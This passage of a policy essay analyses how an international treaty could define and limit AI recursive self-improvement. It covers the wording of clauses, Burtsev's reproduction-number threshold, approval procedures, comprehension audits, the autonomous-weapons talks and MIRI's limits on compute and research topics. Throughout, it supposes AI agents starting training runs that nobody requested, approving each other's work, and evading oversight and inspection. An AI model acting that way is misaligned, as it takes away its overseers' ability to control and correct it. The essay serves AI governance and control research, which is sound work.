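| Same model family | Covered if the small model joins the family | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the weights change |
| Same developer | Covered unless another company trains the small model | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the weights change |
| Any successor | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the weights change |

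The narrowest reading covers only a model that changes its own weights, so it misses nearly all the important cases. For example, a model could design, train and test a far stronger replacement without improving "itself". The family reading covers this case, but a company can avoid it by giving the replacement a new name. Renaming does not avoid the developer reading, but that reading misses cases where one company's model improves a rival's, either because the rival trains on its answers or because the weights are public.

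Only "any successor" covers all of these routes, but it also covers much else. Since AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' new code, practically every new frontier model is a successor. The word therefore no longer separates suspicious projects from ordinary ones, and the clause depends entirely on its exception for authorised work. That may be acceptable, but the drafter should then spend more effort on authorisation than on the word "itself".

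The last two columns of the table are the same in every row because all four readings concern models. Whether an agent's edits to its own software count depends on whether the clause says "AI system" or "model". The Beijing scientists and the campaigners wrote "AI system", which can reasonably include the prompts, tools and memory around the model. In that case the clause needs an exemption for trivial changes, such as an agent's saved notes. If the drafter writes "model", the agent is free to rewrite all of its tools and instructions, including in ways that make it much better at research.

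The IDAIS scientists partly settled the matter by extending their red line to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", in a sentence that the campaigners left out. This wording covers a stronger replacement, whatever it is called and whoever develops it, but not the small, weak models that laboratories train by the thousand for experiments. It would allow distillation into a much weaker model but require approval for distillation that matched the original.

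The sentence is ambiguous in two ways. An agent that wrote 1% of a new model's training data has contributed to the model, but it is unclear whether the agent was "creating" it. It is also unclear how to compare the two models' abilities, which do not lie on a single scale. A small model that an agent trains to search for mathematical proofs may be better than the agent at proofs and useless at everything else. Comparing the two models only on their ability to do AI research would best fit the clause's purpose.

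### What counts as an improvement

The most convenient meaning of "improve" is a higher score on a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do, because it gives an inspector a number to check. But nearly any further training raises some score, and often lowers another, so the clause would need to name the tests. A laboratory could then evade the clause by training a model that did badly on the listed tests and well on everything else. This definition would also prohibit useful repairs. If agents retrain a model so that it refuses dangerous requests more often, its score on a safety benchmark goes up.

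A clause that ignored cost would miss one of the main ways AI speeds up AI development. Lower cost does not change a model's answers, but it allows more research. If agents halve the cost of running a model, the laboratory can run twice as many of them on the same chips, and a team of 2,000 agents may get through much more research than a team of 1,000. Faster training code, like the code Claude produced in Anthropic's test, also lets a laboratory try more experiments.

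In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev defines capability so that making AI smarter and making it cheaper to run count on the same scale. He fixes a set of tasks and a tolerable level of error, then measures how cheaply AI can complete each task at constant prices. Capability is the weighted average of the logarithm of each task's old cost divided by its new cost. If the cost of every task halves, capability rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. A treaty could use the same method with a set of research tasks, but states would have to agree on the set and replace tasks as models learned to do them.

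Greater research ability is the meaning closest to recursive self-improvement. A ban based on it would not cover an agent that made a model better at translating poetry. It is also the hardest meaning to measure, because good research includes choosing worthwhile problems, and success may take months to show. A model could also become much better at breaking into computers without becoming better at research, so a treaty using this meaning would need other clauses to cover such dangers.

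Whichever meaning a drafter picks, the campaigners' "significantly" also needs a numerical threshold and a period over which to measure gains. If the treaty called a 10% gain significant and counted each change separately, an agent could make its training code 1% faster every night without breaking the rule, and after a year the code would be about 38 times faster. The clause therefore has to count cumulative gains from a specified starting point. The Beijing scientists avoided this problem by leaving the word out, but their wording covers every trivial gain.

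### "Limit" and "until it can be done safely"

The two appeals of September 2026 have no exception for approved work. AI Safety Connect and its partners want governments to limit recursive self-improvement regardless of who ordered it. Such a limit addresses the objection that research can escape human control even while people direct all of it. It would also restrict far more than a ban on unsanctioned self-improvement, since managers at the leading laboratories requested the fastest projects there.

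"Limit" is weaker than "prohibit", and neither appeal states how much would remain legal. A limit could mean a cap on the share of research that agents do, a slower schedule or a complete stop. The condition for ending the limit is just as ambiguous. "Until it can be done safely" requires someone to judge that it is safe. Brakel's limit, which lasts until the research "has been done", could expire when the researchers finish, even if they found no solution. A treaty that used either phrase would have to name the body that decides and the evidence it needs.

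The civil-society groups note that companies already set, measure and judge their own limits. To fill the gap, they want governments to turn these limits into "a common, independently verified threshold". They also propose an authority to which developers must show that their models are safe, including models used only internally.

The companies' own limits are a weak basis for the rest. Even METR's evaluators could not determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. There is also no agreed point to verify. Daily Sabah describes recursive self-improvement as a stage at which AI could design and train the next generation with "little human involvement", which OpenAI expects to reach by March 2028 and treats as a goal. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes it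 as AI that "can build itself". A threshold at "little human involvement" limits how a laboratory organises its work, while one at "can build itself" limits what its models can do, even if people still do most of the building.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies with 1,386 signatories, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development". The statement does not mention self-improvement, and its phrase avoids the word "itself" by referring to an activity that companies carry out and can report. But the phrase covers this work whether or not anyone requested it, and the statement does not propose a pace. Other drafts avoid the term "self-improvement" by restricting computing power or research topics.

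### A mathematical threshold

Burtsev offers the most precise candidate for a common threshold. He borrows an idea from epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. In his model, each gain in AI capability has two opposite effects on later progress. It makes research more productive, because better AI does better research, and it makes further progress harder, because the easy discoveries have gone. The reproduction number R compares them:

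R = (χ × *a*) / σ

The numerator is the returned gain from his model, described earlier. The denominator, σ, is the rate at which progress gets harder as capability rises. A small extra gain leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is greater than 1, but its effects fade if R is less than 1.

In the earlier example, the cycle returned a gain of 10%. If the same advance makes the next one 8% harder, R is 10 divided by 8, or 1.25. If it makes the next one 20% harder, R is 0.5. The delay before a gain returns, τ, limits the speed of growth. With R at 1.25 and a delay of six months, a small lead can grow by at most a quarter every six months, however many chips the laboratory buys.

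This is a far better definition of recursive self-improvement than "AI that improves itself" because it separates a self-reinforcing process from one that is merely fast. But it would be very hard to apply as a legal test, first because the quantities are hard to measure. To find *a*, the potential gain, an inspector would have to know how productive a laboratory would have been with weaker AI. Burtsev has no direct estimates of *a* or of how quickly progress gets harder, and chooses values to illustrate different outcomes. In his scenario of weak amplification, the formula puts the peak of R at about 1.06, so a 6% error in any of the three quantities would be enough to make a violation look like compliance.

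A violation would also be hard to detect. When R is just above 1, the amplification is slow and resembles ordinary progress. In the weak scenario, R falls below 1 again before AI reaches the model's illustrative threshold for general intelligence. An inspector who arrived after that drop would find the laboratory in compliance, though it would still have the lead it gained from the violation.

Keeping R below 1 does not guarantee a slow pace either. In Burtsev's mildest scenario, R never exceeds 1, yet the feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years, from year 96 to year 74. These dates come from assumed numbers and are not forecasts, but the same reasoning applies with other numbers. Extra chips or staff can also speed up research without changing R, at least in the simplest form of the model. A state could therefore advance quickly without breaking a limit on R, even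 if the pace worried its rivals.

Responsibility is even harder to assign because laboratories learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories would each have an R of 0.7 on their own. If discoveries also pass between them, adding 0.5 in each direction, the pair has a combined R of 1.2. Progress then amplifies itself even though neither laboratory has crossed the threshold, and the treaty's drafters would have to decide whether to restrict one laboratory, both, or the exchange of ideas. Restricting the exchange would conflict with the aim of increasing transparency, if the treaty also had that aim.

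R also has little to do with permission. A laboratory where people approve every change can have an R above 1 if they work efficiently, while an agent that secretly trains one small model will hardly change R. So even a perfect measurement of R would not reveal the unsanctioned run that most governments seem readiest to ban. The parts of the formula are more useful than R itself. A treaty body could ask laboratories to report how many AI-proposed improvements reach the next model and how long a development cycle takes, and investigate sharp changes.

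### How the four texts treat the two opening cases

A treaty aimed at unsanctioned self-improvement should permit the researcher's overnight project on the training recipe and prohibit the training run that nobody requested.

| Text | The researcher's project | The unrequested run |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Permitted if setting the task counts as assistance, and "able" does not mean skill | Prohibited if the new model roughly matches or exceeds the agent's abilities |
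| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, FAQ example | Permitted if "capable" does not mean skill | Prohibited only if "themselves" includes new models and the gain is significant |
| AI Safety Connect | Permitted or restricted, depending on the threshold | Probably missed if the run is small |
| Türk, as Brakel paraphrases him | Possibly restricted | Probably missed |

The wording of the two appeals from September 2026 could wrongly limit the researcher's project and fail to cover the unrequested run. The project is part of the company's deliberate use of AI to improve AI, so it counts toward any limit on that use. The run is a single event, probably too small to reach a threshold, and the company did not "use" anything, since it did not know about the run. This is not a drafting mistake, because the appeals were written out of concern about acceleration, but their wording cannot serve as a ban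 on unsanctioned runs. A treaty meant to limit acceleration and ban unsanctioned runs would need two clauses.

The Beijing sentence comes closest to sorting the cases correctly, and it would do better if it dropped "be able to" and prohibited only the act. The researcher's agents could then keep their skills, and the laboratory would break the rule only if a run went ahead without approval. The sentence about systems "of similar or greater abilities" should stay, because without it the new model might not count as "itself". The rule would still let an agent train a weaker model without approval. Whether that exemption is sensible depends on how dangerous a weaker model can be, and an agent that can start a small run unnoticed may be able to start a larger one.

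## Defining approval: who may authorise, for what, and when it counts

The Beijing wording allows self-improvement with human approval but does not define approval. A drafter must decide who may give it, how much work one approval covers, how long it lasts and what record it leaves. No treaty has settled these points for AI research, so the case for each option rests mainly on how laboratories work.

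### Who authorises

Approval from the researcher who runs the agents would prove little more than that someone requested the work, because this researcher wants the project to go ahead and will rarely refuse. The researcher does know the work best and can approve it without delay. Accepting their approval would also make the overnight project on the training recipe legal and the run that nobody requested illegal.

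A company officer, such as a head of research, can see how much computing the company's teams use in total and can answer for the company if something goes wrong. But officers read less of the code than their researchers do and feel the same pressure to release the next model first. A national regulator does not profit from a release, so it can more easily refuse approval. However, it needs staff who can judge a training plan, and many people with that skill work for the laboratories. Its government may also want the country's laboratories to beat foreign competitors.

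Only an international body could refuse approval to a state. To get approval, a government would have to describe its best laboratory's plans to an organisation that employs its rivals' citizens, and let that organisation stop research the government considers vital to its security. The United States has rejected any global mechanism to control AI and would not agree to this now. Governments would find it easier to accept a body that received notice of large programmes but could not veto them.

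The treaty could also assign approval authority by the size of the project. Researchers could approve small experiments, a named officer could approve large training runs, and the regulator could approve any programme in which agents train a successor to the laboratory's best model.

Only a person or a body of people may approve the work. Otherwise, in a laboratory where agents start most of the other agents, one agent could approve another's run and the paperwork would look complete. An agent should be able to delegate part of a task that a person has authorised, but not enlarge the task. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to speed up some training code and allows it to test the result on small models. The agent may tell five others to run those tests. If one of the five starts training a replacement for the whole group, the researcher's request does not cover that training.

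### One change, one run or one programme

Requiring people to approve each change gives them the most influence, since nothing enters a model or its code until somebody has accepted it. It would also end most overnight experiments, because the agents would have to wait for a person after every step.

Approving each training run suits a treaty better, because a run has a beginning and an end, uses specific chips and produces a specific model. But laboratories train thousands of small models, and an agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions without a training run.

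Approval of a whole programme avoids both problems but can be too vague. An approval to "improve our models" would cover the researcher's project, the director's month-long closed loop and arguably the unrequested run. The treaty could require each approval to state the programme's purpose, which models may do the work, what code and weights they may change, and how much computing power they may use.

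Separating permission to experiment from permission to adopt the results would help even more. Agents that test a hundred recipes overnight would need one approval beforehand. A person would then have to specifically approve using the winning recipe in the next large model, or adding a new model to the agents that do research. There are far fewer of these decisions than experiments, and they come at the point where a flaw could start to spread.

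Approval should count only if it comes before the work. Suppose the laboratory discovers the unrequested run the next morning and its director signs a form approving it. If the signature made the run legal, a willing director could legalise any run afterwards. The clause should treat the run as a violation, require the laboratory to report it, and let staff keep the new model only to study what happened.

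### Expiry and records

Long approvals save work, but the agents improve while the approval stays the same. Claude improved so quickly in Anthropic's test of speeding up training code that a manager who approved a one-year programme in May 2025 would have ended up authorising much more capable agents than the ones they knew. Very short approvals have a different problem, since someone who renews forty a week will soon stop reading them. A reasonable compromise is an approval that lasts several months but lapses early if the laboratory assigns a new model to the work, exceeds the computing limit or has a serious incident.

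The simplest record is a signature in a log. It reveals few secrets, but it shows only that somebody approved something. A fuller record would add the model versions, the test results the approver had seen, and the parts of the work that nobody had read. The last entry would be the most valuable, because the approver would have to find out what had gone unread. The laboratory should keep the record where its AI agents cannot edit it. Foreign inspectors could use such records as evidence, though laboratories will be less willing to share more detailed ones.

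### Approval by decree

A government can get around nearly all of this with one decree: "The national laboratory's agents may develop successor models until further notice." If the treaty lets a national authority approve a whole programme with no end date, the decree legalises a closed loop in which AI agents keep developing new models without any further human decision. The central weakness of an approval clause is that it restrains AI systems that act alone but not the states that can approve what those systems do.

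A government that only wants to ban unrequested runs may not mind this weakness, which is part of what makes such a ban negotiable. But the clause offers very little to a government that fears its rival's authorised programme. The treaty could exclude open-ended approvals and forbid any authority to waive the separate decision to adopt a successor. The rival would then have to renew its decree and find somebody to sign for every new model, but it could still do both.

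International law makes states answer for some of what they authorise. The usual reference is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under the articles, a state answers for its own organs, such as a ministry, even when they exceed their instructions. It answers for a private company mainly when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later acknowledges and adopts the company's conduct as its own.

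Control is a demanding test. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. But the court did not attribute their violations of the laws of war to the United States, because it lacked proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in question. By the same reasoning, a company's training runs are not attributable to a government just because it gives the company a permit and cheap electricity.

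| What happens | Is the run an act of the state? |
|---|---|
| An agent at a government laboratory starts a run that nobody requested | Probably, since the state answers for its laboratory even when the laboratory exceeds its orders |
| An agent at a private company does the same | No, unless the state directed or controlled the work |
| A regulator licenses a company's programme | Not because of the licence alone |
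| A government orders a company to run a closed loop | Yes |
| A ministry takes over the model from an unrequested run and declares the run its own | Probably, through adoption |

The first answer is only "probably" because the commission had people and organisations in mind, not AI agents. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that lawyers should extend the articles by interpretation, so that states answer for the AI agents they deploy. It also argues that making the agents legal persons is unnecessary and could be counterproductive. But the paper does not cover agents that private companies deploy, and private companies run the leading American laboratories.

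The treaty needs a separate duty for these companies. Each state would promise to make unauthorised runs illegal and to take reasonable steps to prevent them. A state that did nothing would then break the treaty, even though the run itself was not its act.

Under the law of responsibility, a government that decrees a closed loop will also find it hard to blame a machine if the successor damages another country's networks.

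*Treaty-Following AI* mainly proposes that developers build agents that obey their users except where an order would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would usefully refuse to start an unapproved run, but it would still obey the decree, because under an approval clause the decree makes the run lawful.

### The rubber stamp

In an online debate about the Global Call for AI Red Lines, one questioner objected that a person who rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions might not slow an intelligence explosion by much, especially at an aggressive laboratory. A careful laboratory would also have trouble reviewing so many decisions properly.

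A hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 agents, each proposing 20 changes a day, would need 20,000 approvals a day. Fifty reviewers working eight hours without breaks would have 1.2 minutes for each change. That is enough time to read a summary, which another agent probably wrote. If a proper review takes half an hour, the fifty reviewers could handle 800 changes a day, or 4% of the total. Reviewing every change would take 1,250 reviewers.

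Human review is much more feasible if people review only the changes that the laboratory wants to adopt. If 1% of changes get that far, there are 200 a day and the reviewers have two hours for each. This is the practical argument for separating experiments from adoption. However, agents and automatic tests then determine which changes people see.

Some researchers have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they did not work much faster. Giving reviewers more time may therefore not be enough if they are losing the skills they need.

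Under the narrow ban, approval has meaning even when the manager giving it understands none of the code, because the manager can still distinguish a run that somebody requested from one that nobody did. Bodkin and colleagues' conclusion that approval without comprehension is meaningless is therefore too strong for that ban, but it is right about the larger danger that people lose control of research they have authorised.

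### Comprehension audits

The proposed remedy is the comprehension audit, which independently examines whether the responsible humans understand the AI-produced research they approved. It does not test the model or the code.

Expert auditors spend months inside the laboratory, following its experiments, code and release plans. They choose a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or an experiment's conclusion. One contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it. The auditors pick some at random and others because they are important or show signs that nobody read them closely, and they prepare without telling the team.

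The team then has a meeting at short notice, perhaps ninety minutes long, that resembles a thesis defence. Its members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails, and they follow up on anything that sounds rehearsed. At least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, though nobody has to know everything. The auditors want to know what people understood when they approved the work, so the team has to disclose anything it learned afterwards.

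Bodkin and colleagues set three depths of understanding:

| Depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process and decisions behind the work |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, where the team need not know more than the field does |

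Every team would fail without the "limited" category, since nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. But the category also means a team can pass even if its new model has a dangerous flaw somewhere in its parameters.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it repairs specific gaps by a deadline, or fail. A single critical gap means failure. The laboratory must then pause development and release of everything that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has caught up. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything and the laboratory must withdraw the affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. A team that misses the meeting faces the same pause until it attends. Individuals face no penalty, partly because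 frightened people are more likely to cram or bluff.

Random selection lets a few audits reveal a widespread problem. If a share *p* of all contributions would fail, *n* independent audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. When only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding in a laboratory, but poor at finding a single important change that was misunderstood.

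Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects to see whether people are paying less attention. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate where there was evidence of AI use, and to 46% where there was none. The share of changes that got a formal review from another person held up better, at around 80% for changes without detected AI use. That share fell from about 50% to below 30% for accounts that submit changes in bulk with automation tools, although the fall was smaller among projects active throughout.

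These figures measure attention per line of code, not how well reviewers understand it. Reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before and spreading them over nearly three times as much code. The pattern may also be different in the leading laboratories' private code. Still, the trend is what we would expect if the rubber-stamp objection were right, and it appears even in changes with no detected AI use.

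No frontier laboratory has piloted these audits, and the grading rules need practical testing. Few outsiders have the expertise to conduct the audits, and those who do often depend on the laboratories for access. Auditors could miss a secret project, especially a small one. An audit would also not slow a laboratory whose staff understood their work well, so it cannot serve as a limit on speed.

### Audits between rival states

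Comprehension audits would work badly as a foreign inspection. An auditor with the source code, months inside the laboratory and enough expertise to question the staff would have what a spy needs. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this as a trade-off between security and transparency that affects security agreements in general. The trade-off is especially severe here, because a Chinese auditor who could judge an American training recipe could probably reproduce it. A country that failed an audit would also suspect a political motive, because the failing grade would halt the research of the auditor's rival.

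A more practical arrangement would have each state license its own auditors and a treaty body handle the steps that reveal the least. The body could draw the random sample from a list of coded project names, check that the meetings took place on time and receive the grades. Foreign experts might sit in on audits of old work whose secrets had lost their value. This arrangement would show a rival that audits were taking place, but not that the auditors were strict. The United States and China could therefore begin comprehension audits only as a duty that each government promised to impose at home.

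### "Human control and judgment" in the weapons talks

States have spent more than ten years discussing how much human involvement international law requires for autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so one state can block an agreement.

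Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe the central dispute, in which some states wanted the law to require "meaningful human control" while others said the human involvement needed depended on the context. The expert group's 2019 report did not mention human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*. The group's chair later proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise, and by 2025 most states had endorsed it. They still disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan thought existing law already implied such a requirement, whereas the United States saw control and judgment only as useful guidance.

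States also disagreed about what the words meant. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records a consultation in May 2025 at which Russia called the term subjective and the United States objected that states interpreted it differently. South Korea wanted a footnote to explain it. South Africa said that control concerned the engagement of a target, while judgment concerned the decision to authorise the weapon's use.

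The argument over when people must exercise control is the most relevant to AI research. Germany said that people would exercise control mostly before the weapon selected a target. Human Rights Watch wanted control at the time of the attack, and pointed out that a kill switch's usefulness depends on how long the operator has to use it. Germany's view would let a laboratory director approve a month-long closed loop in advance, whereas Human Rights Watch's view would require people to stay involved while it ran.

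The draft that states considered in September 2026 was more specific. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the components of control in its paragraph 36. They included a responsible chain of command, limits on the time, area and scale of an operation, a guarantee that only a human could change the mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Russia had mentioned several similar measures in 2025, although it wanted each state to choose its own. All the components in the draft have close equivalents in AI research, where a laboratory can name a responsible officer, cap computing and time, prevent agents from changing their own assignment, and keep a way to stop them.

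An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had warned that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". On the last day of the September talks, the United States and Russia got several safeguards removed, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation. The investigation also found that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting and made changes faster than small delegations could follow, according to 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026).

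Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final report of the talks kept human control and judgment but dropped references to predictability and reliability. The organisation had also urged states to put the word "human" before both "control" and "judgment". The chair of a later meeting speaks of "control and human judgment" in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. That wording leaves room to argue that a machine may exercise the control.

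Turkey had put its own reading on record before the report was adopted. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. The delegate added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. A government could interpret an approval clause for AI research in the same way, which would let it rely on its decree and give it a reason to keep auditors out.

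In November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold favours a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

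A treaty between the United States and China would not need Russia's consent, but it would need that of the United States, which resisted both the general phrase and some of the specific safeguards. A phrase like "meaningful human approval" could still attract wide support, because each government could interpret it to fit its own practice. The disagreement would return once someone had to apply the phrase to a training run. Negotiators would do better to start with the particulars, such as who signs, before which step and for how much computing, and to define "approval" as meeting them. This might fail too, since two governments got the specific requirement for human review of targets deleted. But they had to object openly during the negotiations, whereas a government that signs a vague phrase can wait until the first dispute to reveal how it interprets it.

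## Limits that do not depend on approval: compute, waiting periods, research topics and capability

A government can legalise a closed loop by decree if the treaty requires only that someone with authority approve it. A treaty can close this gap by limiting something that approval cannot change, such as the size of a training run or the age of the model that does the research. Such a limit binds the minister and the laboratory's director as well as the agents. But these quantities are only proxies for danger, so every such limit blocks some harmless research and allows some dangerous research.

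### Numbers and purposes in arms control

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 between the United States and the Soviet Union prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, whatever their purpose. Either country may test a new warhead at 140 kilotons, but may not explode an old one at 160 kilotons to check that it still works.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 instead bases its prohibition on purpose. States may not develop or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same anthrax culture can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme.

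The purpose test has remained useful because it covers organisms that nobody could engineer in 1972. But it requires outsiders to find out why a laboratory is doing its work, and the convention created no inspectorate to do so. The Soviet Union joined the convention but kept running a large weapons programme for years. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that Boris Yeltsin later admitted a violation, and that the United States and Russia have continued to accuse each other.

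The 150-kiloton limit also led to disputes over compliance, because seismologists had to estimate yields from shock waves, which depend on the rock as well as the bomb. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after both countries had accepted measurements at each other's test sites. Still, the dispute was about a physical quantity, so better measurement could help settle it. The limit's more serious weakness was that both countries could keep developing warheads beneath it.

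A purpose test for AI research would be very easy to pass. If a treaty permitted any automated research with a safety justification, a laboratory could justify almost all of its work, because agents that make training more stable help produce models that are both safer and more capable.

AI researchers also see the problem with numerical limits. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group disagreed about whether red lines were a good response. A former employee of a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red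 line is, the "more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk".

Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds, partly because a threshold chosen today may look silly in a few years. The paper's abstract reports more broadly that almost all participants favoured some form of transparency. These findings are compatible because a person can want both reports and limits. The paper's counts of participants who expected companies to reserve such models increasingly for internal use are harder to reconcile. The abstract reports 17 of the 25, while the body reports half of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

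The sample is small and self-selected, ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how many researchers hold each view. The forecaster's point is still good, and it applies to every limit below.

### Limits on the size of a training run

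The most detailed proposal for numerical limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

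Article IV of a treaty text posted with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a usable clause that requires states to ban "any training run exceeding 1e24 FLOP or any post-training run exceeding 1e23 FLOP" (1e24 means 10²⁴).

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | The laboratory needs no approval and files no report |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, with all the training code; an international agency can refuse, monitor or pause it |
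| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The middle band does involve approval, but by an international agency rather than the laboratory's own government. The run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can keep extending that period and states can appeal against excessive delays.

The definitions in *Article II* close some obvious loopholes. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as training runs. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. A laboratory therefore could not keep improving today's best model on a huge scale.

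None of this requires distinguishing between human and AI researchers. A training run of 10²³ FLOP falls in the middle band whether a person or an agent started it, or if no one can determine which did. If a director orders a month-long closed loop, the same thresholds apply to every training run in the loop, and the director cannot raise them by decree.

But under this simple rule, the unrequested run from the opening cases would be legal if it used less than 10²² FLOP, and the laboratory would not have to report it. MIRI's approach is to keep every new model weak enough that who asked for it matters much less. A treaty that combined the compute limit with an approval clause would cover more than either alone, since the approval clause would prohibit the small unrequested run and the compute limit would limit what the decree could allow.

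Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. The ban would start below the amount of compute used to train some well-known open models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train either model again from scratch, though existing models could stay in use.

A fixed threshold also becomes looser as training methods improve. Suppose new methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After two years, a run at the legal limit would produce a model that once required nine times as much computing. The treaty's technical body can change the thresholds, but it would have to notice the improvement first.

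Counting each run separately creates another gap. A laboratory could do a thousand runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP without having to report any of them, although together they would use nine times as much computing as the largest legal run. The definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches" (systematic trials of different training settings), which might cover some large sets of experiments. But a laboratory could argue that a thousand agents testing a thousand different ideas are not one search. A rule that added up all the training in a project over a month would be clearer, though many useful experiments would still be too small for this kind of limit to restrict.

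The draft supports the thresholds by prohibiting any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore easily cross the reporting threshold in secret, but would find the ban much harder to break.

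Computing used to run a finished model (inference) does not count as training. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that running a model for longer can make it more capable, and that governments might then have to monitor inference as well. Agents also use inference to write code and plan experiments, so a laboratory could comply with every training threshold and still have thousands of agents looking for better methods.

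### Limits on research topics

MIRI's answer to better methods is to restrict the search for them. *Article VIII* of the treaty text lists the research that the agency must classify as either "controlled", which means that states monitor it and open it to review, or "banned":

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient
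- training methods that work on scattered computers or ordinary consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

As with compute, the rule applies whether humans or AI systems do the research. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. If a state licensed human AI scientists, for example, a company could avoid the licensing requirement by replacing them with agents. *Article VIII* requires the state to prevent banned research by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which includes the company that runs the agents.

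The researcher's overnight project on the training recipe would be at least controlled under this list, and perhaps banned, even though a person requested it and would review the result. Each of its small models might stay below 10²² FLOP, but the project's purpose is to improve the methods for training the laboratory's models. A government that wants to keep directed automation, as most leading governments do, could not accept the list without large exemptions.

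The treaty's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" also leaves out methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. This leaves agents free to rewrite their own instructions and tools, as does a clause that says "model" instead of "AI system". A drafter worried about self-improvement would have to narrow the exemption.

Research topics are not really countable either. The agency has to judge whether a change "would improve model capabilities", and often nobody knows that until someone has tried it. *Article VIII* lets the agency's research division interpret the categories, move the boundary between controlled and banned work, and answer researchers' questions about particular cases. That flexibility is useful in a fast-moving field, but governments would be signing a list without knowing its final contents.

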